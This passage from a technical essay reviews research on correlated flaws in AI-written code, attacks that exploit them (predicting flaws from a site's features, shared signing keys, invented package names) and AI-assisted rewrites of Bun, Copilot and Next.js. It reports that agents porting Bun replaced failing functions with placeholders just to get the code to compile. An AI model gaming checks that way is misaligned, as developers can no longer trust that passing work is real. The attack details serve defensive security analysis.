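| Factors and Factorials, 1 in 100,000 | 2,093 | 1,206 | not reported | 100,000 |

Pairing a human program with an AI program usually worked best, and for some sets of 3n+1 programs, these pairs failed together less often than they would have if their failures were independent. This happened because human and AI programs tended to fail on different inputs. On 3,725 of the 5,000 test inputs for 3n+1, human programs failed about 43% of the time, while programs from commercial AI models failed only about 2.5% of the time. Littlewood and Miller had shown that such complementary failures were possible, and here they occurred without anyone designing for them.

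The advantage did not extend to the Factors and Factorials task, where most of the AI programs failed on nearly all the test inputs. Almeida and colleagues suspect that the models had trouble with requirements such as the exact format of the output. If so, the failures came from a shared misreading of the specification rather than from difficulty with the mathematics.

The effect of mixing languages also varied. For 3n+1, at an average failure rate of 1 in 20,000, pairing a C++ program with a Java program gave a ratio of 44,378 when AI models wrote them and 193 when humans did. But for Factovisors, at a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the human pair did better, with a ratio of 817 against 349 for the AI pair.

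Models also have a temperature setting, which controls how random their output is. Raising it from 0.5 to 1.5 made AI programs fail on more varied inputs, but it cut the number of valid Factovisors programs from 3,723 to 1,964. The higher temperature did not change how well AI programs complemented human ones.

### Why the largest ratios mislead

The most extreme result was a ratio of more than 2.9 million, for pairs of a human program and one from an open model in the 3n+1 task. If the programs failed independently, the ratio would be 100,000 at that failure rate. Almeida and colleagues warn that the figure is deceptive because the open models failed often and on inputs where human programs rarely did, so almost all of the pair's reliability came from the human program. They also note that few faulty programs remain after so much filtering, so one type of fault can dominate the result.

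The ratio can be large even when all the faulty programs are identical. Suppose one program in a thousand has a flaw, and every flawed program fails on the same 1% of inputs. A program chosen at random fails with an average probability of 0.00001. A random pair fails only if both programs have the flaw and the input triggers it, so its probability of failure is 0.00000001 and the ratio is 1,000.

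In this example, the ratio is high because flawed programs are rare. Having few flawed programs is good for a defender, but it comes from better programming rather than from diversity. Some of the large ratios in the study probably have the same cause, since the filtered sets were mostly perfect programs.

The benefit was smaller in the sets that Almeida and colleagues used to study temperature, which included all the valid programs. In those sets, pairing an AI program with a human one reduced failures by a factor of about 2.3 for 3n+1, 8.2 for Factors and Factorials, and 15.2 for Factovisors.

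### How far the three studies agree

The three studies seem to disagree about how much AI-made diversity helps. Ron and colleagues recommend it, Nogueira and colleagues found modest gains, and Almeida and colleagues found some very large ones. The results differ partly because the studies counted different things as failures.

A pair that fails only when both programs are wrong will always look better than a trio that fails when two of its programs are wrong. In the reconstruction of the first study's data, voting in trios reduced failures about threefold, but pairs of the same programs would show an almost sevenfold reduction by Almeida and colleagues' measure. Such a pair also needs some way to tell which answer is right when its programs disagree. Nogueira and colleagues used a stricter standard, under which a vote had to be right on every test of a problem.

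The results also depend on the task. The antimissile program had one step that many models got wrong in the same way, whereas 3n+1 was difficult for people and easy for commercial models. Nogueira and colleagues averaged over hundreds of problems, so their result is the best guide to a typical case. They argue that contest problems give versions the best chance of failing independently, since real software has vaguer specifications. But contest problems also leave little room for different designs, and a difference in design kept Lighthouse working when two other Ethereum clients failed. Versions of larger programs could therefore fail together either more or less often.

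The effect of stronger models is harder to predict. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models, but programs from the same strong model still tended to fail together, especially on edge cases. The agents in Ron and colleagues' study were mostly more capable. More than half of the programs they wrote were flawless, but most of the faulty ones contained the same mistake.

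Littlewood, Popov and Strigini had already found that better programs do not reliably make voting more valuable. When they removed the worst programs from the 1986 data one at a time, the benefit of voting fell from 19-fold to sevenfold and then rose as high as 92-fold. In the NASA data, it ranged from twofold to 64-fold and tended to be smaller when the programs were more reliable. None of the three AI studies tested the strongest models available at the end of 2026. Those models probably write fewer flawed programs, but the remaining flaws could be either more or less widely shared.

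Despite these differences, all three studies found that AI programs generally fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. The two that compared sources directly also found that combining programs from different sources usually works better than taking more programs from one, as Littlewood and Miller's theory predicts. A defender who already uses several models might therefore gain from adding some human-written code.

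### What these tests can show about attacks

When each machine runs its own variant, the variants don't vote on an output, so the important measure is how many of them fail on the input an attacker chooses. In Ron and colleagues' data, an average program failed on 0.04% of random inputs, but the worst inputs made about 37.5% of the programs fail.

Suppose the circumcircle mistake were an exploitable flaw. The earlier profit model assumed a million machines worth $1 each, a finding cost of $100,000 and a porting cost of $50. With those figures, an attacker would make about $274,000 if the machines were split equally among these 48 programs, compared with $900,000 if they all ran the same flawed program. The attack would still be profitable, but the profit would be about 70% lower because some of the programs lack the flaw.

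The edge-case results are also more relevant to security than the overall averages. Attackers often look for unusual inputs, and Nogueira and colleagues found that programs were most likely to fail together on those inputs.

Stopping when variants disagree lets fewer wrong answers through than voting does. Knight and Leveson mention that the Airbus A310 used two separately written programs to control parts of its wings, and disconnected the system if their outputs differed too much. Swedish railway signals turned red when two programs disagreed. In the reconstructed AI data, on one of the 419 inputs, 31% of random trios of programs would vote for the wrong answer. All three programs would be wrong in only about 5% of trios, so a system that stopped at any disagreement would rarely accept a wrong answer. But the same input would stop about 72% of such systems, and a stop might be all that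 an attacker wanted.

The main limitation of these experiments is that they measured wrong answers, and a wrong answer, such as an incorrect circle calculation, usually isn't a security flaw. The experiments also tested only inputs that the specifications allow. Nogueira and colleagues had an AI agent check that each test input followed the rules of its problem. Triggering a buffer overflow like the one Slammer exploited requires an input that breaks the rules, so a program could pass every one of these tests and still have that flaw.

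## Security flaws that recur across AI-written programs

Other researchers have looked directly at whether the same security flaws recur across AI-written programs. If they do, a company that uses one model to write all its software creates a monoculture, even if no two of its programs share a line of code.

### Predicting hidden flaws from what a website does

Kordonsky, Levi and colleagues (2026) tested whether an attacker can guess the flaws in an AI-written website without seeing its code. The attacker must know which model wrote the site and have access to the same model. They get the model to write practice sites, scan those for flaws, and build a lookup table, called FSTab, of the flaws that tend to come with each visible feature, such as a login form or a file upload. The attacker then visits the real site, notes its features, and looks up the flaws that the model usually builds into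 them.

The team made tables for six models: GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok and Composer (from the coding tool Cursor). These models wrote 1,050 programs, including 900 fairly large web applications of five types (online shops, internal company tools, social media, blogs and dashboards). Two scanners, CodeQL and Semgrep, searched the source code for known insecure patterns, and software matched each finding to one of 59 features. The tables include only combinations of feature and flaw that occurred at least three times. They rank flaws higher if they are unusually common with a particular feature, and lower if they are common across all features.

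For a typical new site, the table returned about five likely flaws with CodeQL and eight with Semgrep. At least one of them matched a scanner finding on 69.4% of sites with CodeQL and 72.5% with Semgrep. When the same number of flaws was picked at random from the same list, at least one matched on 10.1% of sites with CodeQL and 20.3% with Semgrep.

Always guessing the most common flaws would beat random guessing, so Kordonsky and colleagues repeated the Semgrep test without the three most common flaws. The table still succeeded on 63.6% of the sites that had other flaws, compared with 18.3% for random guesses.

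Making a table is cheap. Accuracy stopped improving after about 20 practice sites, and at the study's prices, 20 sites from Claude 4.5 Opus, the most expensive model, cost about $24. The models' work for the main experiment cost $419 in total.

A hit in this study is a match with a scanner finding, not a working exploit. When the team checked a sample of findings by hand, 82% of CodeQL's and 74% of Semgrep's were real insecure patterns. Scanners can be much less accurate. In a hand check of a few dozen of the most serious alerts on other AI-written applications, only a handful were real, according to *Security issues in vibe-coded web applications* (2025) by Invicti, a company that sells a web security scanner.

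Kordonsky and colleagues also tested the table's predictions on one site, a matchmaking service written by Grok. The predicted flaws were in the search and login features. In a local test of the kind of text matching the search used, a 30-character input took 6.7 seconds to process, long enough for repeated requests to tie up a server. The login did not block a rapid series of attempts, so an attacker could keep guessing passwords. A third attack remained unproven because the site's database was not running. The predictions covered two of the site's four types of flaw.

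All the targets were web applications, which have many visible features to look up. Results were more erratic on the 150 smaller programs, which averaged 2.5 such features instead of 8.6. Nobody knows how well the method would work on an operating system or a car's control software.

The table mainly weakens the protection that comes from hiding a flaw. Even if a company keeps its AI-written code secret, attackers can study the model that wrote it and reuse what they learn, instead of studying the company's site from scratch. This matters most for small targets. Suppose 10,000 sites with different code are each worth $50 to an attacker. If finding a flaw in one site costs $200, none is worth attacking. If a table cuts the cost to $10 per site and a third of the sites are exploitable, attacking all of them makes a profit of about $67,000.

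### Reworded prompts and different types of program

A company that wants variants could give one model the same task in different words. Kordonsky and colleagues tried this with the practice sites, using five wordings of each task. Each wording produced a version of the site, and they calculated what share of all the feature-and-flaw combinations they found appeared in more than one version. The table below shows this share and the hit rates for new sites. All the figures are based on CodeQL. The hit rates are averages over the five types of application, so they differ somewhat from the overall 69.4%.

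| Model | Hits on new sites | Hits when the table had no practice sites of that type | Flaws found in more than one of five versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84% | 81% | 23% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 85% | 79% | 21% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76% | 71% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 60% | 57% | 30% |
| Composer | 78% | 75% | 36% |
| Grok | 77% | 75% | 12% |

The last column is more encouraging for defenders than the rest of the study. Even for Composer, almost two thirds of the flaws appeared in only one of the five versions. If each version ran on a fifth of a company's machines, a typical flaw would expose only that fifth. But an attacker would look for a recurring flaw, and a hit rate of 60% to 85% means that such flaws usually exist.

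Some of the variety may also come from differences between the prompts. In the example that Kordonsky and colleagues print, the original prompt asks for a text editor, but two of the rewordings leave it out. Programs written from those two don't do quite the same job, and they can't have flaws in a feature they lack.

The tables predict flaws nearly as well on types of site they were not built from (middle column). A table built from shops, blogs, dashboards and social media sites can predict flaws in an internal company tool, which suggests that the flaws come from general patterns in how the model writes code.

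Kordonsky and colleagues also make a less convincing argument for this. On average, a flaw found in one type of application was about 18 percentage points more likely to appear somewhere in the other four types than to appear twice within its own type. But the other four types contain four times as many programs. If a model wrote 25 programs of each type and a flaw appeared at random in 2% of its programs, the two probabilities would be about 87% and 22%, even if the flaw had no special tendency to spread between types.

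### Using the wrong model's table

The models share some flaws, so a table made for one is still useful against another's sites. Kordonsky and colleagues tested this by looking up each site in a table from one of the other five models, chosen at random. With Semgrep, the share of a site's flaws that the table predicted fell by 16.4 percentage points, or by a factor of 1.36. These figures imply a fall from about 62% to about 46%, so roughly three quarters of the predictive coverage remained.

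The tables overlap a lot. The tables for five of the six models include a missing limit on how often someone can send requests, the flaw that allowed endless login attempts on the matchmaking site. Five also include leaving Flask, a framework for Python websites, in a debugging mode meant only for developers.

Mixing models therefore helps only in part, because a defender can expect many of the same types of flaw from every model. An attacker who works out which model wrote a site can also recover the lost quarter of the coverage by using a few practice sites to make the right table. Mixing models gives lasting protection only where one model avoids a flaw that another has. Some models are more distinctive than others. For Grok's sites, using the wrong table cut the hit rate by 25.7 points.

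The test compares types of flaw, so it doesn't measure how much work it takes to adapt an exploit from one program to another. Programs from two models may both let an attacker insert commands into a database query, but if the flaws are on different pages and the programs use different databases, the attacker needs two exploits. Because all 1,050 programs were AI-written, the test also can't separate the habits of AI models from those of web programmers in general, who also forget to limit login attempts.

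A much smaller comparison had a similar result. Kahn and Hastings (2026), in *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, gave ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini the same three office tasks, such as sending a batch of emails. Of the 17 types of flaw in the nine scripts, nine appeared in code from all three assistants and only three appeared in code from just one. However, the reviewer was another AI system, Claude Code, which could report no more than five flaws per script and may have picked the same five obvious ones each time.

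Changing the programming language may do more to change which flaws appear. In *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (2026), the most common flaw in Python code was showing users internal error details (21.7% of flaws). In JavaScript, it was passing unchecked data to an outside service (44.3%). But passwords written directly into the code were common in both languages.

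### Why different models make the same mistakes

The largest study of shared errors didn't involve code. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. They asked how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong:

| Set of answers | Models | Same wrong answer | If models picked wrong answers at random |
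|---|---|---|---|
| Helm, a Stanford leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Some agreement is natural, because one wrong answer is often more tempting than the others, to people as well as to models. But on the Hugging Face questions, agreement was about seven points higher for two models from the same company and eight points higher for two with the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for company and architecture. One pair from different companies, Google and Writer, gave the same wrong answer more than 99.8% of the time.

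A defender who picks the best model from each of several companies may therefore get less variety than expected. It is uncertain whether this applies to security flaws, since a program can go wrong in far more ways than a multiple-choice question has wrong answers. Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite tendency in contest programs, where stronger models overlapped less with other models.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) suggests that a program's routine details are more likely to become uniform than its overall approach. Burtch analyzed 61,565 programs submitted to 285 machine-learning contests between 2019 and 2026. Many set a random seed, an arbitrary number that makes a program's random choices repeatable. By May 2026, 91.9% of the programs with a seed used 42, a joke from a Douglas Adams novel, up from about 42% when ChatGPT came out. Variable names and routine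 data handling also became more alike, but the contestants' overall approaches stayed as varied as before.

Burtch attributes this to people still choosing the approach themselves but leaving the details to the model, which fills them in the same way for everyone. The contests reward original solutions, so ordinary business software may be less varied. The details people leave out often include security measures. Someone who asks for an online shop will describe the products and the checkout, but probably not the limit on login attempts or the check on who may see an invoice.

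### When one guess works everywhere

AI models most clearly create a software monoculture when the same attack works on different programs without changes. Invicti generated 20,656 web applications with a range of models and found that each model reused its own set of passwords and secret keys across applications. The key "supersecretkey" appeared in 1,182 applications, or about 6%.

Many websites use such a key to sign the token that a visitor's browser sends after the visitor logs in. The token records who the visitor is and whether they are an administrator. Anyone who knows the key can create and sign a token that gives them administrator rights. Invicti did this on a restaurant-ordering application written by GPT-5, using that model's most common key. An attacker could try the same short list of keys on every site, whatever its programming language or design. Owners may replace the keys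 before putting a site online, so the share of real sites at risk could be lower.

The remedy is a very old form of diversity, which is to have the software generate a random key when someone installs it. The attack depends on copies sharing the same key, so rewriting the rest of the code would not stop it.

Invented package names are a similar problem. Programmers install packages of ready-made code from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. AI models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. An attacker can register an invented name and upload malicious code under it, and anyone who follows the recommendation will then install that code.

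Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave about 40,000 programming prompts to each of five models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist. The models invented 2,282 different names, and any two models shared on average 22% of their combined names. All five invented the same 104 names, which are less than 5% of the total but, by Churilov's counts, make up 42% of all mentions of invented packages. As with difficult inputs, the average overlap understates the danger, because an attacker can choose the most widely shared names.

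The invented package names also recur when one model answers the same question again. Xygeni's *Slopsquatting Evolution* (2026), a security company's article, cites an experiment in which researchers ran the same prompts ten times and 43% of the invented names appeared in every run. The article also describes an invented npm package name, react-codeshift, that spread to 237 code repositories through AI-written instructions for other AI agents. A security researcher registered the name before an attacker could.

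Churilov estimates that a similar search for invented package names would cost about $1,160, and registering a package is free. Few attackers seem to have tried this so far. About 1% of the invented names were registered as real packages within six months, and at least one of those packages was malicious. Registry rules also block many names. PyPI told Churilov that 41 of the Python names on an earlier version of the shared list were open to registration.

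*Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that larger models invented package names at rates 16 to 21 percentage points lower than smaller models from the same family, but none of the eight models reached zero. *PackMonitor* (2026) proposes checking package names as the model writes them. The check needs a list of trusted packages, because an attacker can register an invented name so that the package exists.

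### Whether prompts, reviews or rewriting can remove shared flaws

*The Illusion of Secure LLM Code* (2026) notes that in earlier studies, prompts that mentioned security did not reliably remove flaws across tasks and models. In *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws* (2025), Yan, Vaidya and colleagues had models write themselves warnings about likely flaws before writing the code. This reduced flaws by only 1.9% on average, though by 12.4% for GPT-4o. Warnings that named the flaw and explained how it could arise in that task worked better than vague ones.

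Yan and colleagues also gave the models CodeQL's findings and asked for repairs. All of them improved, and GPT-4o reduced the targeted flaws by 7.3% to 15.7%, depending on the task set. These were older models, and current ones may make better use of the same findings.

Such results count flaws but don't show how many programs share the ones that remain. A scanner recognizes known patterns, such as a database query that includes a visitor's text. It has no rule about who should be allowed to see an invoice, so if a model omits that permission check from every variant, the flaw will remain in all of them after scanning and repair. Asking another model to review the code may not help either. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that models trained on similar data share coding errors, and that anything shared by the models that write, defend and test the code becomes a target for attackers.

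Secure code can also become insecure when someone asks for an ordinary change. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Usability as a Weapon*, took tasks that models had completed securely and added requests designed to make an insecure solution more convenient. Requests for extra features introduced a flaw in 82% to 86% of cases, even though a secure solution existed. Requests for changes such as simpler code introduced a flaw in 56% to 61%.

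In one example, Li and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash three requests about a program that looks up student records. One asked for partial name matching, another for simpler code and the third for more flexible queries. Each time, the model switched to inserting the user's text directly into the query, which lets an attacker change what the query does. Variants written to different requirements could end up with the same flaw in this way, and an attacker could try to cause this by filing the same feature request with several projects.

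Increasing a model's randomness does not reliably make its code more varied either. Wu and colleagues, cited by Kim and colleagues, found that a model's code varied less than the human code it had learned from, and that changing the prompt or the temperature (the setting that controls randomness) did not fix this.

Kordonsky and colleagues suggest rewriting the features that a model usually gets wrong, such as logins, uploads and payments. They leave open whether training models to produce more diverse code would make their flaws less predictable. Burtch's results suggest a simpler experiment, in which the developer chooses a different security design for each variant instead of leaving the choice to the model. One variant might check permissions in the database and another in the web server. The experiment would measure how many variants a single attack defeats.

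Uniformity may work better than diversity against some flaws. A web framework could limit login attempts by default, which would protect every site built with it, whichever model wrote the rest of the site's code. But those sites would also share any flaw in the framework.

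## New bugs from AI rewriting, and the work of keeping variants correct

Rewriting a program can remove old flaws but also add new ones. Three large rewrites from 2026 show what the work now costs and which mistakes get past the usual checks. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a browser, moved from the Zig language to Rust. *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) covers GitHub's move of its Copilot agent software from TypeScript to Rust. *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week* (Faulkner) describes vinext, Cloudflare's replacement for the website framework Next.js.

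| | Bun | Copilot agent software | vinext |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 11 days | About 14.5 weeks | One week |
| Cost of AI use | About $165,000 | About $120,000 | About $1,100 |
| Main checks | Existing tests, two AI reviewers for each change | Automated tests, human review | About 2,100 tests, AI reviewers |

Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year to port Bun by hand. The AI price of $165,000 is low for one rewrite, but a hundred versions at that price would cost $16.5 million. The LessWrong proposal for two versions of every function would cost much less because it needs only one extra rewrite.

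### Bun and the Copilot agent

Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, now works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. An unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 wrote much of the Rust port. Many bugs in the old version, such as using memory after the program had released it, came from managing memory by hand. Rust's compiler rejects safe code that makes this mistake.

About 64 copies of Claude translated 1,448 Zig files as literally as they could. For each change, two other copies saw only the new code, with instructions to assume it was wrong. The port also had to pass Bun's own tests, about 60,000 on Linux. These were in TypeScript, so they worked for both versions.

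The agents did not always do what Sumner meant. When Sumner told them to get the code to compile, they replaced functions that had errors with placeholders. Sumner then told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a long comment to justify it.

By July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions, things that had worked before the port and broke because of it. All 19 had fixes. The new version also fixed 128 bugs in the last Zig release.

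Most of the regressions came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In Zig, the code inside an assertion (a check that something is true) runs in every build. The Rust port used a type of assertion that the compiler removes from the version for users, along with any code inside it. One of these assertions contained a step that the program needed, so a feature worked in developers' test builds but failed for some users.

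Another regression involved an off-by-one error that the port copied from the Zig code. A wrong size limit elsewhere in the port allowed real projects to trigger it. The Zig version for Mac and Linux would have corrupted memory by writing past the end of a block, but the Rust version crashed instead.

Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, was skeptical of the port. On July 27, more than ten weeks after Sumner merged it, no regular Bun release contained it. Over 18 days, the number of open pull requests (proposed code changes) from Bun's AI bot had risen from 1,277 to 2,475. Someone has to decide what to do with each pull request, even though it isn't a confirmed bug. However, Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code had used the port since June, and Sumner reports that barely anyone noticed.

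GitHub's port was slower and more gradual. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the team split the work into 128 pull requests and kept releasing new versions throughout. Stephen Toub, who led the port, writes in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026) that a rewrite of this size would have taken too many resources before AI agents. Teammates reviewed the work, but Jovanović points out that no human read all 800,000 lines.

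### Cloudflare's replacement for Next.js

In February 2026, Cloudflare's Faulkner had Claude write vinext, a new program that offers website developers the same functions as Next.js, rather than translate Next.js line by line. More than 1,700 tests checked individual parts of vinext, and 380 checked whole pages in a browser. Many of the tests came from Next.js's own test suite. Faulkner called vinext experimental, although a US government website was already using it.

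Within days, the security company Hacktron scanned vinext overnight with its own AI tool. Hacktron's *vinext* (2026) lists 24 flaws that a researcher confirmed by hand, including four critical ones. Several share a cause, and two have negligible severity. Sanglé-Ferrière (2026) reports in *How we found and fixed a critical auth bypass* that a second company's AI agents found a critical way around vinext's login checks. Both companies sell such tools, so they benefit from alarming results, but Cloudflare fixed the flaws that Hacktron reported.

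The most serious flaw could give one visitor another visitor's login session. It appeared only when several people used a site at once, and the tests sent one request at a time. In another case, the part of vinext that checked permission didn't recognize the web address of a protected page, but the part that served pages did. Hacktron notes that the code in each part was correct by itself.

A third flaw shows the risk of rewriting from a description. Websites often keep a copy of a response to send again quickly. Next.js has a rule against sharing these copies between visitors when the request includes login details. Hacktron found no mention of the rule in the official documentation or the tests, and attributes the rule to earlier incidents on live websites. The new program lacked the rule, so it could send one visitor's data to another.

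Three months later, in May 2026, the makers of Next.js and of React, the library it builds on, disclosed a set of flaws. Cloudflare's *WAF and framework adapter mitigations for React and Next.js vulnerabilities* (2026) lists 12 advisories, six of them high-severity, and reports that the latest vinext had none of the flaws. Three of the six let attackers bypass Next.js's middleware, the code where many sites check permissions. Vinext once had bypass flaws too, but in different code, so an exploit for one framework would probably have failed on the other.

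In some cases vinext was safe only because it lacked the feature that contained the flaw. It also still depends on React, and an older version could have brought a React flaw into vinext, so Cloudflare changed the setup tool to require a patched one.

Next.js had at least a dozen flaws that vinext did not, but the first release of vinext introduced about two dozen new ones. A company that had split its websites between the two in February would have had some protection from the May flaws, but half its sites would have started out with vinext's critical flaws.

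### Why flaw rates are hard to compare

These counts don't measure how often AI writes vulnerable code. Bun's 19 regressions in about 780,000 lines come to one per 41,000 lines, but most are ordinary bugs, and the count includes only those that people have noticed. The 24 flaws in vinext come from one night's scan of a program less than two weeks old.

Benchmarks usually measure a model's output before anyone repairs it, whereas companies test and repair code before releasing it. At one point in the Bun port, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors, and none of those reached users. Benchmark results also depend heavily on the task. For instance, the earlier finding that feature requests usually led models to introduce a flaw came from requests that researchers had designed to elicit flaws.

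Good comparisons with human-written code are even scarcer. Hacktron says first versions written by people are just as fragile in its experience, but it gives no figures. The 12 advisories for Next.js show that a popular framework can have serious flaws after years of use. They don't show which program is safer, because different people searched each one for flaws, with different tools and for different lengths of time.

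### What a memory-safe language adds

Bun's port to Rust improved its security, but this benefit doesn't depend on diversity, since it remains even if every machine runs the same Rust program. Ciocarlie and colleagues also treat translation into memory-safe languages separately from diversity, as its own item on their list of tasks for AI agents.

The protection is incomplete because about 27,000 of the 780,000 lines in Bun's Rust code are in blocks marked "unsafe", where the compiler can't guarantee memory safety. Bun also includes large C and C++ components, such as the JavaScript engine from Apple's Safari browser. A memory error in that engine could affect both the old and new versions of Bun. GitHub gained less protection from this change because TypeScript already manages memory automatically. It did gain speed, with the new software running at least three times as fast in its benchmarks.

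A literal translation also makes a poor second variant. If a company ran the Zig and Rust versions of Bun side by side, an exploit for a memory error would probably fail on one of them, but both would usually share any logic flaw in the original.

*The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) lists large rewrites at companies including X and Discord. Most replace one program with another, which adds no variety. Shopify, however, is replacing its shared mobile code with two separate programs, written in Swift for iPhones and Kotlin for Android. The article argues that sharing code used to be cheaper than maintaining two versions, and that AI has changed this. If so, companies may create some diversity without planning it for security.

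### Ways to check a variant

A software maker can check whether a variant does the same job as the original in several ways:

| Check | What it covers | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The project's tests | Cases that someone thought to write down | Everything else, such as many simultaneous visitors |
| Replayed fuzzing inputs | Millions of generated inputs, run on both versions | Differences on inputs that the fuzzer never generated |
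| Fixed transformation rules | Every variant made with the rules | Mistakes in the rules or in the software that applies them |
| Formal proof | Every possible input | Anything outside the mathematical model, such as timing |

Tests are weakest when the rewriting system can see them, because it can keep changing the code until they pass. In one trial, a mostly automatic system translated six interpreters from C to safe Rust. The translations passed all the tests supplied with the originals, but only 62% to 92% of tests the system had never seen.

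A fuzzer generates large numbers of unusual inputs and watches for crashes. After the port, Bun's developers ran its parsers, the parts that read files and code, on 100 billion such inputs, which led to about 15 fixes. Developers who save the inputs can also run them on the old and new versions and compare the results. They don't have to work out the right answers in advance, because they can use the old version's results as the reference.

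Fixed rules, such as those in a randomizing compiler, don't require a separate check of every variant. If swapping two instructions is safe under certain conditions, it is safe wherever those conditions hold. But the compiler can make only the changes its rules describe.

An AI model could rewrite code freely if a formal proof step then rejected any version that isn't equivalent to the original. Ron, Gaspar and colleagues (2024) built a tool that does this in *Galápagos*. They took 30 functions from six widely used C projects, including the encryption library OpenSSL and the video software FFmpeg. GPT-4o wrote 20 new versions of each function, ten in C and ten in Go. The tool compiled them, ran the projects' tests and then used Alive2 to look for a proof of equivalence.

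| Versions that | In C | In Go |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o wrote | 300 | 300 |
| Passed the project's tests | 248 | 207 |
| Alive2 proved equivalent | 97 | 73 |
| Were still distinct after full compiler optimization | 72 | 21 |

These results give 170 proved versions and 93 distinct ones. The paper's introduction has higher totals, 234 and 126, which don't match its results tables.

Of the 455 versions that passed the tests, 285 failed the proof stage. Alive2 couldn't determine whether some of these were correct because they used instructions it couldn't process. Others were wrong, including a version of fBlaMka, a function in the encryption library libsodium that adds two numbers to twice their product. For the inputs 131,074 and 51,111,936, the original returned 13,398,943,041,538 and the new version returned 7,235,012,610. The wrong result is exactly what you get by keeping only the last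 32 bits of the product before doubling it.

That version had passed libsodium's tests. Comparing its output with the original's would have caught the error, because the two differ for almost any pair of large random numbers. For a calculation like this one, replaying generated inputs through both versions gives much of the benefit of proof with little effort.

The number of distinct versions fell because an optimizing compiler often turns different source code into identical machine code. Having an AI model write functions and then proving them equivalent is a slow way to get differences that a compiler such as DivCon can make in seconds.

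The proved versions did help against compiler bugs. Ron and colleagues tested three known bugs that made the Clang compiler turn correct source code into wrong machine code. They built programs that ran the original function together with its new versions and stopped if the results differed. In all three cases, only the original triggered the bug, so the program stopped instead of using the wrong answer. Running two versions took about twice as long as running one.

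### Why exact equivalence keeps logic flaws

Two functions R and V are equivalent if V(x) = R(x) for every input x. Suppose R is part of the invoice server and has a flaw: it returns someone else's invoice when a user requests it. Every variant proven equivalent to R returns the same invoice, so it has the same flaw.

Memory errors are different because C leaves the result of a buffer overflow undefined, so an equivalence proof usually doesn't require the new version to do anything in particular in that case. A variant can refuse the oversized input and still count as equivalent. But it has to preserve a missing permission check, because sending the invoice without the check is well-defined behavior.

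A defender who wanted variants to behave like the original only on inputs it handles correctly would first have to identify the inputs it handles wrongly, and anyone who knew those could fix the original instead.

Stricter checks keep more new bugs from reaching users, but they also leave less room for a variant to fix an old logic flaw by accident. If no test covers requests for other people's invoices, a variant that refuses them will pass, but so will one that grants them. The same kind of gap in the tests let vinext's flaws through.

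Investigating differences may therefore be better than discarding every variant that differs. When a new version refuses a request that the old one accepts, a reviewer can check which is right. Usually the new version will be wrong, but when it is right, the maker can fix the old version's flaw everywhere it occurs, which is better than having it in only half of the versions.

Proof also works only for small pieces of code so far. The functions in the Galápagos tests were two to 34 lines long, called no other functions, and only calculated a result from their inputs. The tool could not handle a typical permission check, which has to look up the user in a database.

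### Patching and supporting many variants

Even two ways of building one program can make a fix incomplete. In May 2026, the Next.js team released a patch for a flaw that let attackers bypass middleware. According to GCVE, a vulnerability database, the patch did not work for some sites built with Turbopack, one of the framework's build tools. The team had to release a second patch.

Someone has to check each separately written variant for every newly reported flaw. With 100 variants, the 12 advisories from May would require 1,200 checks. AI agents could do most of them, but wrongly marking a variant "not affected" would leave it exposed. Attackers can also learn from a published fix for one variant what to look for in the others, so the maker has to patch them all at about the same time.

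New features also multiply the work, because each variant needs its own implementation. The scheme with two versions of each function limits this work, since a patch changes only the versions of the functions involved, however many different programs users have.

Under that scheme, two correct functions can still fail together, as the two parts of vinext did. A program with 10,000 functions has about 50 million pairs of functions, and each pair has four combinations of versions. But one program tests many pairs at once, so a set of 80 randomly assembled programs would almost certainly include all 200 million combinations. The tests would still have to trigger the failure, and faults that involve three or more functions would need a larger set.

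Crash reports become harder to read because the same fault may appear in different places in different variants. But once the maker has rebuilt each user's variant from the stored record, the differences between variants can help locate the fault. Suppose 20 users report the same crash and all have the second version of one function. If versions are assigned at random, there is about a 2% chance that any of the other 9,999 functions also matches across all 20 users.

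Auditing is harder when every user's copy of a program is different. If the copies are identical, auditors can examine one and users can compare theirs with it. With varied copies, an attacker who has broken into the maker's systems could put a back door in one customer's copy, and comparing it with other copies would not reveal the back door. The maker can reduce this risk by publishing the versions of every function, so that an independent auditor can rebuild any customer's program.

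Certification raises a similar problem, because approval usually applies to a specific version of a product. An authority can't certify a million programs one by one, but it could approve the set of rules or the proof checker instead. This suits compiler-made and formally proved variants, but those are also the variants that keep logic flaws. For freely rewritten code, the authority would have to approve each version of each function and then decide how much testing of the combinations is enough.

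### When extra flaws outweigh fewer shared ones

Suppose a program has 10 exploitable flaws. A company replaces it with 10 AI-written variants and runs each on a tenth of its machines. Three of the old flaws remain in every variant and the other seven disappear, but each variant gains 12 new flaws that no other variant has. Assume that for each flaw, there is an independent 2% chance each year that someone finds it and writes a working exploit before the company fixes it.

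| In one year | One program | Ten variants |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws on each machine | 10 | 15 |
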